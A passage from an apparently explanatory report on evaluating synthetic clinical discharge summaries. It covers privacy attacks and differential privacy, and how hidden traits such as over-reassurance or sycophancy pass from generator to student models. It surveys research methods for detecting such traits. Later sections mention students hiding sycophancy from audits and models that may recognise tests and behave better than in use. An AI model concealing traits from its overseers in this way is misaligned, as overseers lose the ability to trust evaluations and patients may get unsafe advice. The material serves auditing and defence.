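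The synthetic summaries contained 27% more text than the real ones but 143% more different words and word pieces (233,845, compared with 96,380). Kiefer and colleagues concluded that the large vocabulary may partly be noise, because a coding model trained on the synthetic notes made errors much like those of a model trained on real notes in which 20% of the words had been swapped at random. Since synthetic text is often repetitive, a reader could mistake such noise for welcome variety.

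Other measures compare whole texts. MAUVE, for example, uses a language model to turn two collections of text into distributions and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on real notes and used it to write new ones. The synthetic notes scored 0.96 when the real notes came from MIMIC, but 0.42 when they came from n2c2, a collection of just 620 discharge summaries. Two sets of real n2c2 summaries scored 0.99 against each other.

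Clinicians can judge whether a note makes sense, which word counts can't measure. Ten medical professionals rated three real and three synthetic English summaries for Kiefer's team, without knowing that some were synthetic. On a scale from 1 to 5, the real summaries averaged 3.5 for medical coherence and the synthetic ones 3.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their average kappa was 0.06, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. With only six summaries and so little agreement, the study could have missed a real difference in quality.

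### Utility

Kiefer and colleagues also trained models to assign diagnosis codes and tested them on real summaries that the generator had not seen. Using 89,098 summaries in each case, they obtained these scores:

| Training notes | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 58.7 | 22.8 |
| Synthetic | 54.8 | 15.9 |

Micro F1 pools the results for all codes, so common codes dominate it. Macro F1 averages the scores of the individual codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. The model trained on synthetic notes lost about 7% of its micro F1 but 30% of its macro F1. A hospital that looked only at micro F1 would underestimate the loss on rare diagnoses.

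The usual target for utility is a score close to that of a model trained on real data. The acceptable gap depends on the task, and a good score on one task does not guarantee a good score on another. As an example, Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues say that notes that mix up high and low blood pressure would be poor training data for a model that classifies patients by their conditions. They also report that incoherent text was often still useful for training, so a high utility score does not show that the notes make medical sense.

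### Privacy tests

The simplest privacy test looks for copying. For each synthetic note $s$, a program finds the distance to the most similar note in the real set $R$:

$$d(s) = \min_{r \in R} \operatorname{dist}(s, r)$$

A distance of zero means that the generator has copied a record exactly. *Improving Clinical Validity* sets a target minimum distance of zero or more, which every dataset would meet because distances cannot be negative. A more useful standard is how similar real notes are to one another.

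Kiefer and colleagues used this standard. They scored each note from 0 to 1 on how many sequences of five words or word pieces it shared with the generator's training notes. Synthetic summaries averaged 0.097, and real summaries that the generator had never seen averaged 0.138. The highest score in both groups was 1.000. The low average for synthetic summaries therefore did not rule out complete overlap in individual cases, but such overlap does not prove copying, since it also occurred in real summaries the generator had never seen.

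Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues point out that higher fidelity can reduce privacy, because making synthetic notes more like real ones can reproduce the unusual details that identify a patient. They conclude that automatic metrics cannot fully guarantee privacy and that people also need to check the text.

In a membership inference test, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the source data. Sun and colleagues gave their attacker the synthetic text, the full record of each target and other text of the same kind as the source data, but no access to the generator. They chose unusual records as targets because these should be the easiest to detect. The attacker trains a simple model of word sequences on the synthetic text and calculates

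$$\Delta P(x) = P_{\text{syn}}(x) - \bar{P}_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Here $P_{\text{syn}}(x)$ is the probability that this model gives to the target record $x$, and $\bar{P}_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the average probability from models trained on other text of the same kind. A high value suggests that the generator learned from the record.

Researchers usually summarise the attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen record from the source data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, which is the usual target. But the AUC is an average over all records, so it can be close to 0.50 even when the attacker can easily identify a few patients.

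In attribute inference, the attacker already knows something about a patient and tries to learn more. MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* describes a related set of tests for models trained on health records. In these tests, the more the attacker knew about a patient, the more likely the model was to leak information. Patients with unique conditions were especially vulnerable. The researchers also distinguished memorized patient data from general medical knowledge. A model that guesses that a patient on insulin has diabetes, for example, has not necessarily leaked anything.

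A developer can test memorisation directly by adding a made-up sentence, called a canary, to a few source records and checking whether the generator ever writes it. The sentence might give a fictitious patient's telephone number. Sun and colleagues used real records for their main attacks, but suggest that canaries could help to show whether text leaked from the private data or came from the generator's original training.

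### Differential privacy

The tests above try particular attacks, and a better attack may succeed where they failed. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit that applies to every possible attack. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the whole procedure that turns real records into synthetic notes, and let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

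$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(x') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. A second number, $\delta$ (delta), allows for a small probability that the limit fails, as *SynthTextEval* (2025) explains.

To see what a value of $\varepsilon$ means, let $S$ be all the synthetic datasets that would lead an attacker to say "this patient's record was in the source data". Suppose the attacker wrongly says this about 1% of the patients whose records were not there. If each patient has one record and $\delta$ is zero, the inequality limits how often the attacker can be right about patients whose records were there:

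| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible share of source patients identified |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | More than 99.9% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less, but they show how quickly the guarantee weakens. Sun and colleagues report that practitioners generally consider an $\varepsilon$ of at most 5, or even at most 1, strong protection. Clinical studies sometimes use higher values. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), three physicians assessed notes generated with an $\varepsilon$ of 8.

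The differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. MIMIC-IV, for example, covers about 524,000 admissions of 257,000 patients. If the procedure protects each admission with an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the guarantee for a patient with ten admissions has an $\varepsilon$ of 10.

The most common way to obtain this guarantee is to limit the size of the update from any one record at each step of the generator's training and add random noise to the total. The guarantee also covers everything the generator writes and any student trained on that text, because later processing cannot weaken it.

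The noise makes the notes less useful. Sun and colleagues generated MIMIC discharge summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, trained a classifier on them to assign broad groups of diagnosis codes, and tested it on real summaries. Always predicting the most common labels would score 52.5. The last column shows how much of the gap between that score and the real-data score each set of notes closed:

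$$\text{Gap closed} = \frac{F_{\text{syn}} - F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{real}} - F_{\text{base}}}$$

| Training notes | Micro F1 on real notes | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 76.3 | 100% |
| Synthetic, no differential privacy | 70.7 | 76% |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 63.5 | 46% |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 59.6 | 30% |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 62.3 | 41% |
| Synthetic, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 52.2 | −1% |

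Stricter privacy did not always lower the score, but at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the notes scored no better than a fixed guess. Fidelity, as measured by MAUVE, also fell on the n2c2 summaries, from 0.42 to 0.02 at every level of privacy tested.

Sun and colleagues also found signs of leakage from n2c2 notes generated by another method with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5. At some settings, their attack slightly exceeded the theoretical limit, though only within narrow ranges. This could be due to chance, or the generator may have seen some of the "private" text during its original training, which the guarantee does not cover.

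### Why a privacy check cannot reveal a trait

The privacy checks all test whether the synthetic text reveals something about the patients in the source data. They can miss traits of the generator, which can come from its original training, later fine-tuning or its prompt and need not depend on any patient.

For differential privacy, the formula itself shows this. The text depends on the source records $x$, but also on the generator's starting weights $w$ and its prompt $c$. Writing these out gives

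$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(w, c, x) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(w, c, x') \in S] + \delta$$

The same $w$ and $c$ appear on both sides of the inequality, so it limits the effect of changing one patient's record but not the effect of changing the weights or the prompt. A developer could replace a reliable generator with an unreliable one and keep the same $\varepsilon$.

If a generator never uses the hospital's records, its output is equally probable with or without any of them, so $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, which is the strongest possible guarantee. The generator in the owl experiment wrote its numbers without using any hospital's private records, so it would have had this guarantee for them, but its student still acquired the preference for owls.

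Many synthetic notes are written from invented profiles, as in the NHS project, so there is no source dataset to leak from. Developers therefore cannot test whether a particular record was in the source data, or plant a phrase there to see whether the generator repeats it. The generator may still repeat text memorised in its original training, including text about real people. Comparing the notes with the hospital's own records would not detect this, because the memorised text came from somewhere else.

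Such earlier exposure does happen with research data. Sun and colleagues found that about half of one collection of cancer research text appeared in the public training data of OLMo-2, an open American model. They also estimated a 9.5% overlap between a restricted collection of patients' posts about drug side effects and a large public collection of web text. Developers of closed models do not publish their training data, so a hospital that uses a closed model cannot run this comparison.

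A trait can also come from patients' records. Suppose a generator learns from notes by doctors who all reassure their patients too readily. Differential privacy is meant to preserve patterns that many records share, because these are what make the data useful. With $\delta$ at zero, changing $k$ records can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to

$$e^{k\varepsilon}$$

At an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, differential privacy lets one record change the probability of any given output by a factor of at most about 1.6, but this limit rises to 148 for ten records and to more than $10^{21}$ for 100. It therefore gives some protection against a trait that someone maliciously plants in one or two records, but practically none against a habit found in hundreds of notes.

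### Two generators with the same scores

Suppose the invented hospital is choosing between two generators, A and B, both adapted from the 8-billion-parameter model that it will use as its student. The team that adapted B trained it on friendly replies to worried patients, which made it reassure too readily. Each generator writes 10,000 summaries from the same invented profiles. The data committee still refuses to release real notes for training, but allows the hospital to use 1,000 of them for testing. All the numbers are hypothetical:

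| Check | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of word frequencies from real notes | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Diagnoses within 2 percentage points of their real frequency | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Average overlap with the closest real note | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| $\varepsilon$ for the hospital's records | 0 | 0 |
| Real cases in which the student gives correct follow-up advice | 90% | 90% |

On these scores, the hospital has no reason to prefer A. But each student gave wrong advice in 100 of the 1,000 cases, and the errors differ:

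| Student trained on notes from | Urgent cases told to wait (of 30) | Errors in routine cases (of 970) |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 2 | 98 |
| Generator B | 12 | 88 |

The second student tells 40% of urgent patients to wait, compared with 7% for the first. Its overall score is no lower because it sends fewer routine patients back to hospital unnecessarily. If the hospital discharged 10,000 patients a year and 3% were urgent, the second student would tell about 120 urgent patients to wait and the first about 20.

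In this example, the utility test used the right task and the right kind of notes, and its results contained enough information to detect the problem, but averaging them hid it. If the hospital had tested the students on a different task, such as listing a patient's medicines, no breakdown of the results would have shown the problem.

The example assumes that the trait passes from generator to student, which nobody has shown for a hidden trait in discharge summaries. But if B's summaries visibly favoured waiting, the student could learn to favour it from their content, and the scores in the first table could still be equal.

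### Traits that the usual checks could catch

Fidelity checks catch some traits. Comparing allergy rates, or patients' sex by disease, would immediately reveal skews like the penicillin allergies and the lack of women with colon cancer.

A slight preference in wording is harder to catch, even when the effect is easy to count. Suppose each summary has 500 words, one of which is either "worsen" or "persist". Real doctors choose "worsen" 60% of the time and the generator 70%. In 10,000 summaries, the generator would use "worsen" about 1,000 more times than doctors would, far too many to be chance. But this adds only about 0.00001 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can range from 0 to 0.69. To catch this preference by counting, the hospital would have to know in advance which words to count. Generated notes also differ from real ones in thousands of other ways, most of which have nothing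 to do with a harmful trait.

A utility check can catch a trait that lowers the score on the task being tested. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* provides some evidence of this from school mathematics. Five student models were each trained on a generator's worked solutions, and only some of the generators had a preference for a particular animal.

| Students' average change | Ordinary generator | Generator with a favourite animal |
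|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | +25.2 points | +23.0 points |
| Probability of naming the animal | −0.2 points | +3.3 points |

The difference in mathematics is well within the margin of error. In the Gemma model, which picked up the preference most strongly, the probability of naming the animal rose by 13.3 points. Its mathematics score improved by 23.9 points, compared with 29.3 after training on ordinary solutions. That shortfall might have made a developer suspicious, but only if they had trained a second student on ordinary solutions. Otherwise, they would have seen a large improvement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that subliminal learning does not necessarily reduce performance, because the inherited trait may be benign or harmful.

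Medical benchmarks can miss harmful changes too, as they did in the models that Alber and colleagues trained on medical misinformation.

A stronger objection is that the noise added for privacy might also weaken a hidden trait. If the trait is passed on through very small shifts in word choice, disturbing the generator's weights might obscure those shifts. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

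The closest evidence comes from Hadley and Gultepe, who found that noise in the weights made transfer stronger. But they added the same noise to the generator and student before the experiment began, so the two models still matched. Private training would disturb only the generator, making it match the student less well. This could weaken the transfer, so their result does not settle the question.

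The answer probably also depends on where the noise is added. AUG-PE, one of the methods that Sun and colleagues tested, leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It generates many texts and adds noise to the scores used to choose which ones to develop further. A trait in the weights would be present in every candidate text, so there is little reason to expect the noise to remove it.

Another of their methods, EPSVec, summarises how the private notes differ from ordinary text as a single steering vector. It adds noise to this vector once, then uses it to change the generator's internal activations as the generator writes. In Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments on number sequences, steering a generator in this way passed on preferences more reliably than prompting it. If this also holds for clinical notes, a student with the same base model might learn part of the vector from the synthetic notes.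 The patients would still have the same mathematical protection, but the student could pick up any habit that the vector had captured from the private notes as a whole.

Even if privacy noise turns out to weaken hidden traits, $\varepsilon$ would not measure how much it weakens them. Two generators with the same $\varepsilon$ could start with traits of very different strengths.

### Synthetic trust and published scorecards

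Koul and colleagues use the term "synthetic trust" for unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on synthetic data, based on the assumption that the data preserve the clinical validity and diversity of real populations. They attribute it partly to biases such as overestimating advanced technology, preferring automated results to human judgement, and accepting data that confirm one's expectations. Good scores could easily encourage such confidence in readers who do not know what the scores leave out.

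They suggest measuring synthetic trust by three criteria, with example thresholds:

- a divergence of at most 10% between the synthetic and real distributions
- a drop in sensitivity of at most 5% for underrepresented groups, where sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model detects
- a risk of at most 1% that someone could identify a patient

The article also lists safeguards for each stage of development. During data generation, developers should record the method and the ratio of synthetic to real data, and have clinicians deliberately look for implausible results. During model development, they should measure how much performance drops on real data. After deployment, they should keep comparing the model's accuracy on real patients with its earlier scores on synthetic data. Like the rest of the article, the list is meant for tables of health data, not for text written by language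 models.

Other published sets of checks are narrower. *Improving Clinical Validity* scores tables of patient data for fidelity, utility, privacy and validity, which means that a record breaks no clinical rules. Sun and colleagues test utility, fidelity and privacy leakage in text. Kiefer and colleagues add clinicians' ratings of readability and coherence. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) covers only privacy.

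Several of these sets of checks test a student's performance on a task, and Koul's list comes closest to checking the student's behaviour. It defines deliberate probing by clinicians to cover models as well as data, but places this step in the data generation stage. None of the sets described here compares the student with a control student or tests for changes in behaviour outside the task.

Koul's limit on sensitivity could catch some traits if a hospital applied it to the right outcome. In the two-generator example, the first student detects 93% of urgent cases and the second detects 60%, a difference far above the 5% limit. But the criterion as written concerns underrepresented groups. If the second student were equally reassuring to all groups, comparing its sensitivity between them would not reveal the problem.

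## Tests that could reveal an inherited trait

A hospital can test the notes before training or test the student model afterwards. Testing the notes is cheaper, and an early warning saves the hospital from training a bad model. But most of these tests can only look for a trait that someone already suspects. Researchers also developed them on stories, code, number sequences and short answers, not on clinical notes.

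### Screening the notes for a suspected trait

In the log-linear account, a text's score is how much more probable a system prompt makes it. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* used this score to screen text for social bias, and the prompt was a sentence stating the suspected bias. Any added sentence changes the probabilities somewhat, so the researchers repeated the calculation with 20 harmless sentences of the same grammatical form. For "Men are naturally better leaders and decision-makers", one control was "Eagles are naturally better hunters and aerial predators". They flagged a dataset if the average score for the suspected sentence was more than three standard deviations above the average for the controls.

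The screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets (nine of 12 sets of stories and six of 12 sets of code). It flagged none of the 12 neutral sets, but a test that wrongly flagged one neutral set in five would still have a 7% chance of the same result. It flagged all six datasets with the stereotype about Muslims, but only one of six with the stereotype about men as leaders. Some of the datasets it missed made the student substantially more biased. OLMo's stories with the leadership stereotype raised the student's bias score by up to 22.3 points, yet they scored only 1.2 standard deviations on the screen, slightly less than OLMo's neutral stories.

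The scoring model also has to match the model that wrote the text. When a model from another family did the scoring, even neutral text scored as high as 6.15. A hospital could screen notes from an open model, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't let customers calculate the probability of an arbitrary text. The hospital would also have to write the suspected trait as a sentence, such as "Patients usually worry too much about their symptoms", and compare it with controls like "Gardeners usually worry too much about their lawns".

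Another approach uses the gradient of the training loss, which shows how a model's internal activations would have to change to make a text more probable. Hadley and Gultepe averaged this gradient over number sequences from generators that had been steered with vectors to prefer a particular animal. They then compared the average with the vectors for several animals, without training a student model. In a small Gemma model, the gradient tended to match the right animal's vector. The match was weaker in Llama, and neither model showed a match when the generator's preference came from a prompt. The researchers acknowledge that they would probably not have identified the animals without already having the right vectors.

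A persona vector is a similar direction in a model's activations, but for a character trait such as malice or sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested whether such vectors can pick out harmful training examples. The simplest score is

$$\text{score}(x, y) = v \cdot a(x, y)$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $a(x, y)$ is the model's activations as it reads request $x$ and answer $y$. A more careful version subtracts the score of the answer that the model itself would have given.

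The datasets were half good and half bad, and one contained bad medical advice. The team scored each example with a simple score and with a slower method that estimates how the example would change the model's weights. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how malicious it was. Both methods worked well on medical advice. On school mathematics with deliberate mistakes, the simple score sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the slower method was more reliable. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simple score and about 20 minutes with the slower method. At those rates, a hospital could score 10,000 summaries of similar length in about ten minutes with the simple score, or in more than three hours with the slower method.

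These examples were visibly harmful. Persona vectors may do much worse with hidden traits, because Hadley and Gultepe found signs of the favourite animal in the gradients but not in the activations. The scores can also reflect the wording of the generator's instructions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of text that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. Of eight persona directions, only sycophancy separated the two sets on every fact. But the prompt for the higher-scoring set had told the generator to assert each claim and never qualify it, so the difference in scores may reflect that instruction. A hospital that used persona vectors would need comparison notes written from the same prompt template.

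### Predicting what training will do

Instead of scoring individual notes, a developer can try to predict how a whole dataset will change a model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over a dataset. They then added this average to the untrained model's activations as it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. The datasets had passed keyword and language-model filters, and nothing in them seemed to concern the target. For Qwen3-14B, the share of answers naming the target was:

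| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions were close, but the third badly underestimated the change and the fourth got its direction wrong. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added average and reported the best result. A hospital could not choose the strength this way without already knowing the answer. Every example in these datasets came from a biased generator, so the method might do worse on data where only some examples did.

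Chen and colleagues used their coherence ratings of datasets to forecast whether training would produce a specific bad behaviour. They combined each rating with three other figures, such as how often that behaviour emerged in earlier experiments. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.80, while leading language models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. This method could help detect repeated bad advice in notes. It is unlikely to detect a trait that leaves no visible pattern, because it depends on a model reading the text.

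### Finding a trait that nobody suspects

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* tries to recover the generator's hidden prompt from its text. In theory, with enough unfiltered text, no other prompt makes the text as probable as the one that produced it. The method, called SALVE, has three steps:

1. A program puts a block of adjustable numbers where the system prompt would go, and tunes them until the model predicts the text as well as possible.
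2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model describe the numbers in words.
3. It builds up this description sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the text most probable.

When SALVE was applied to number sequences generated by models with a favourite animal, 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named that animal. It also recovered the preference from some datasets that had barely changed the student models trained on them. A hospital could therefore use SALVE to detect a trait in notes that had seemed harmless when another hospital trained a model on them.

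All the main tests used datasets built to carry a trait. The recovered prompts sometimes contained invented details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt for sycophancy. The researchers caution that a single prompt may describe only the most noticeable effects of a dataset. For discharge summaries, SALVE might describe well how to write one but omit a slight tendency to reassure.

When a steering vector gave the generator its trait, Morgulis and Hewitt could recover the vector. They froze the student's weights, trained a single vector on the data, and described the result in words. The recovered vector closely matched the original, while the same procedure on ordinary data gave a match near zero. Hadley and Gultepe did not achieve this with data from prompted generators. A hospital would rarely know how a generator acquired a trait, so it would have reason to try both methods.

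Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the students' weights. Their method, STIFLE, trains several students from the same base model, each on a different task written by the same generator. Each task teaches its own skills, but the generator's trait should change every student in much the same way. If $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the students' weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between students, the estimated direction of the trait is

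$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

This roughly divides the average movement in each direction by its variance. Suppose three students move 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 units in the trait direction, and 2, 8 and 5 units in the direction of a useful skill. The skill has the larger average, 5 compared with 1. But its variance is 6, while the trait's is about 0.007, so dividing gives about 0.8 for the skill and 150 for the trait.

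The researchers tested this on animal preferences with ten tasks, including news summaries, code and lists of minerals. When they changed a student's weights by a large amount along the estimated direction, the student revealed the trait by mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions. They used only Qwen2.5-7B, and the same instruction produced the trait in every task.

A hospital could try STIFLE by having its generator write several kinds of text and training a student model on each. Using only clinical tasks would be risky, because a tendency such as reassurance might be part of how the generator does those tasks. The method always returns some direction, even when no trait has passed to the students, so someone has to examine what the direction does.

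### Comparing the student with control students

Testing the student directly doesn't require access to the generator's weights or an explanation of how the trait passed. It does require a comparison, because any fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The procedure is:

1. Choose the test cases, the measures and the size of change that would matter. Then test the base model.
2. Train the student on the generator's notes, using the settings planned for real use.
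3. Train a control student from the same base model with the same settings, on an equal number of notes of similar length. These should come from another generator, given the same patient profiles, or from real records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the notes.
5. Give every student the same cases, including tasks that did not appear in training. Whoever grades the answers should not know which student wrote them.
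6. Compare the average for the students with the average for the controls.

Comparing the student and the control with the base model shows how far each has moved. If the base model tells 2% of urgent patients to wait, and both the student and the control tell 5% to wait, the training itself or something common to both sets of notes probably caused the rise. Chen and colleagues apply this idea by counting a change as harmful only if it is statistically significant and larger than the shift that harmless training causes in the same model.

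For generator B in the earlier example, the best control would be notes written by the 8-billion-parameter model before it was trained on friendly replies. A control generator from the same company might have the same fault, in which case the comparison would not reveal it. Real notes avoid that problem, but they differ from synthetic notes in style and content, and they reflect doctors' own habits. Where the data committee allows it, using both synthetic and real notes as controls would help separate the effects of an inherited fault from those of these other differences.

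Many hospitals could afford to train eight students, even on discharge summaries. In the experiments by Wang, Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on one dataset took 28 to 42 minutes on a single processor. Training on discharge summaries would take more time because they are longer than the short answers used in those experiments.

The hospital should also test the exact version that clinicians will use. Developers often store a finished model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, a step called quantization. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports that quantization changes a preference learned through subliminal learning, so test results from the full-precision model may not hold for the compressed one.

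### Clinical traits to test

The following traits would be worth testing in software that drafts follow-up advice:

| Trait | Test cases | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reassurance | Patients who need urgent care | Share told to wait |
| Agreement with a mistaken clinician | The same case with a correct or a wrong statement from a clinician | Increase in agreement with wrong statements, minus the increase with correct ones |
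| Unequal advice | Identical cases with only the patient's sex or race changed | Difference in how often each version gets a test, referral or urgent return |
| Preference for a drug or brand | Cases in which several products are equally suitable | Share of recommendations that name each product |
| False certainty | Cases with a suspected but unconfirmed diagnosis | Share of drafts that state it as confirmed |

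The false-reassurance rate in He and colleagues' X-ray study is a clinical precedent for measuring over-reassurance. A hospital should also count the routine patients whom the student model sends back unnecessarily, because otherwise a model that sent everyone to the emergency department would get a perfect score.

The measure for agreement comes from Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, who used general factual claims, not clinical ones:

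$$\text{Transfer} = \Delta A_{\text{false}} - \Delta A_{\text{true}}$$

A hospital could compare the student model with the control students and calculate $\Delta A$, the difference in how often they agree with a set of claims. The score is $\Delta A$ for false claims minus $\Delta A$ for true ones. Suppose the controls agree with 10% of clinicians' wrong statements about doses and 90% of the correct ones, and the student agrees with 30% and 95%. The score is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points. The subtraction helps remove the effect of a general habit of saying yes, which would increase agreement with both kinds of statement.

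Madl also shows why the controls matter. A separate language model graded free-text replies for the opposite trait, which is contradicting people regardless of the facts. It rated a control student that only avoided taking sides as contrary as the students with the trait.

To test for unequal advice, a hospital can adapt Zack and colleagues' fixed cases or the gender-swap test in Poulett and colleagues' pipeline. Clinicians need to choose cases in which the difference between patients is medically irrelevant. The hospital can then check whether the gap between the sexes is larger in the student's advice than in the controls', since the base model's advice may already differ by sex.

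A student model can inherit a generator's preference for a brand even if it never trains on the brand's name. Madl trained students to match a generator's probabilities for every word except the name of a brand the generator favoured. Across ten brands, the students' average probability of naming the brand rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its starting value. The preference passed through related words that the generator also favoured. In similar tests with other words, the preference passed about as strongly to a separately pretrained model that divided text into the same tokens. A hospital that trains a student on a generator's probabilities should therefore test for brand preferences even if the base models differ.

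A preference for a particular word is the easiest inherited trait to find without knowing which word to look for. Madl compared each student model's probabilities for all 50,000 or so tokens with those of control students and looked for the largest increases. In one test, the favoured word was among the five largest increases for all 32 students. But the method works on single tokens, and a model may split a long drug name into several.

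False certainty has appeared in clinical text too. In Liu and colleagues' rewritten notes, for example, a likely stroke became a confirmed one. If a student gives probabilities, the hospital can also use the Brier score, the average of $(\hat{p} - y)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong diagnosis stated with 90% confidence has a squared error of 0.81, while one stated with 60% confidence has a squared error of 0.36.

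### How many cases and how many students

Suppose the control students tell 2% of urgent patients to wait, and the hospital wants to notice if its own student tells 5%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real difference of this size. The number of cases needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.95]}{(0.05 - 0.02)^2} \approx 585$$

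A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the hospital needs about 590 urgent cases. If 3% of patients are urgent, as in the earlier example, a random sample would have to include nearly 20,000 discharges, or two years' worth at this hospital. Collecting urgent cases deliberately is much more practical. Detecting a large difference takes far fewer cases, only about 20 for the gap between 7% and 40% in the two-generator example.

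This calculation treats each model as fixed, but two students trained on the same notes with different seeds will behave somewhat differently. Suppose that students trained on harmless notes have unsafe rates averaging 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between training runs. If the hospital compares one student with one control on 590 cases each, it will find a statistically significant difference about a third of the time, even if neither generator has the trait. Adding cases raises this false-positive rate, because it measures the chance difference between the two models more precisely.

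The remedy is to count each trained student as one observation. If the spread is the same in both groups, a comparison of four students with four controls, each tested on 590 cases, would have about 80% power to detect a rise from 2% to 5%. The real spread for clinical students is unknown, so the hospital would have to estimate it from its first few runs.

Testing several traits also increases the risk of false alarms. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. Using a 1% level for each test brings this back to about 5%, but raises the number of cases needed from 590 to about 870, before any allowance for variation between runs.

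### What a clean result can miss

Madl's experiments show how a test can give false assurance. The word scan that reliably found brand preferences did not identify sycophancy. It detected something unusual about the student, but no single word accounted for the behaviour. Students acquired about 63% of the generator's sycophancy even though the training left out words of agreement and correction, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it in two model families. The training requests did contain factual claims like those in the test, so the trait was not transferred through wholly unrelated text. Still, a hospital that found no unusual drug names could not conclude that its student was free of other traits.

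A trait that appears only in some contexts can have little effect on a model's overall average. Suppose a student gives unsafe advice in half of the cases involving one drug, which 1% of patients take, and in 2% of all other cases. Its overall rate is 2.48%, and distinguishing this from 2% would take about 15,000 cases per model. Testing patients on that drug separately would take only about a dozen cases. The hospital can't test every drug, diagnosis and template separately, but it can focus on those where bad advice would do the most harm. The format of the questions also matters, as it did in Egan and colleagues' experiments with step-by-step reasoning.

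Multiple-choice tests can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious training examples. Models trained on the remaining data usually did better on multiple-choice questions about bad behaviour, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations. Tests of software that writes advice should therefore assess its written advice.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues warn that repeatedly retraining a model on the failures a test finds can fit it to the test, and may even teach it to hide the behaviour. The hospital can reduce this risk by taking test cases from real discharges in their usual format, and by keeping some cases out of model selection and retraining. It can also compare the test results with daily practice, since a clinician checks every draft. If in the test the student tells 2% of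 urgent patients to wait, but clinicians have to correct that advice for 5% of urgent patients on the wards, the hospital should stop relying on the test and find out why the figures differ.

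## Reducing transfer and recording where text came from

No published study appears to have used clinical notes to test a precaution against hidden transfer. The evidence comes from tests on number sequences, school mathematics and short answers, so a hospital that adopts one of these precautions should still compare its student model with control student models.

### A generator with a different base model

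The simplest precaution is to choose a generator whose base model differs from the student's. This should weaken hidden transfer, because the signal depends largely on shared starting weights. Some transfer can still occur between different base models. Besides the weak transfer from Qwen to Llama described earlier, Feng and colleagues cite some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen.

This takes little computing power. If the notes have to stay on the hospital's own computers, the hospital could use an open Llama model to write the training notes for a Qwen student. But if another team had already adapted the student's base model to clinical writing, the hospital would have to give up using that model as the generator. It would also have to find out which base model each product was built on, and suppliers may not disclose this.

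Using a different base model does not stop a student from learning visible errors and stereotypes. If almost everyone in the notes is allergic to penicillin, any student trained on them will learn that pattern. A different base model also does not block faint traces of meaning, which passed between model families in the phantom transfer experiments. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* links such transfer to requests on a broad range of subjects. Feng and colleagues also cite work in which ordinary language influenced unrelated models more readily than numbers did. Clinical notes are ordinary language about many subjects, so the hospital would still need to count and compare what they contain.

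### Several generators and reworded prompts

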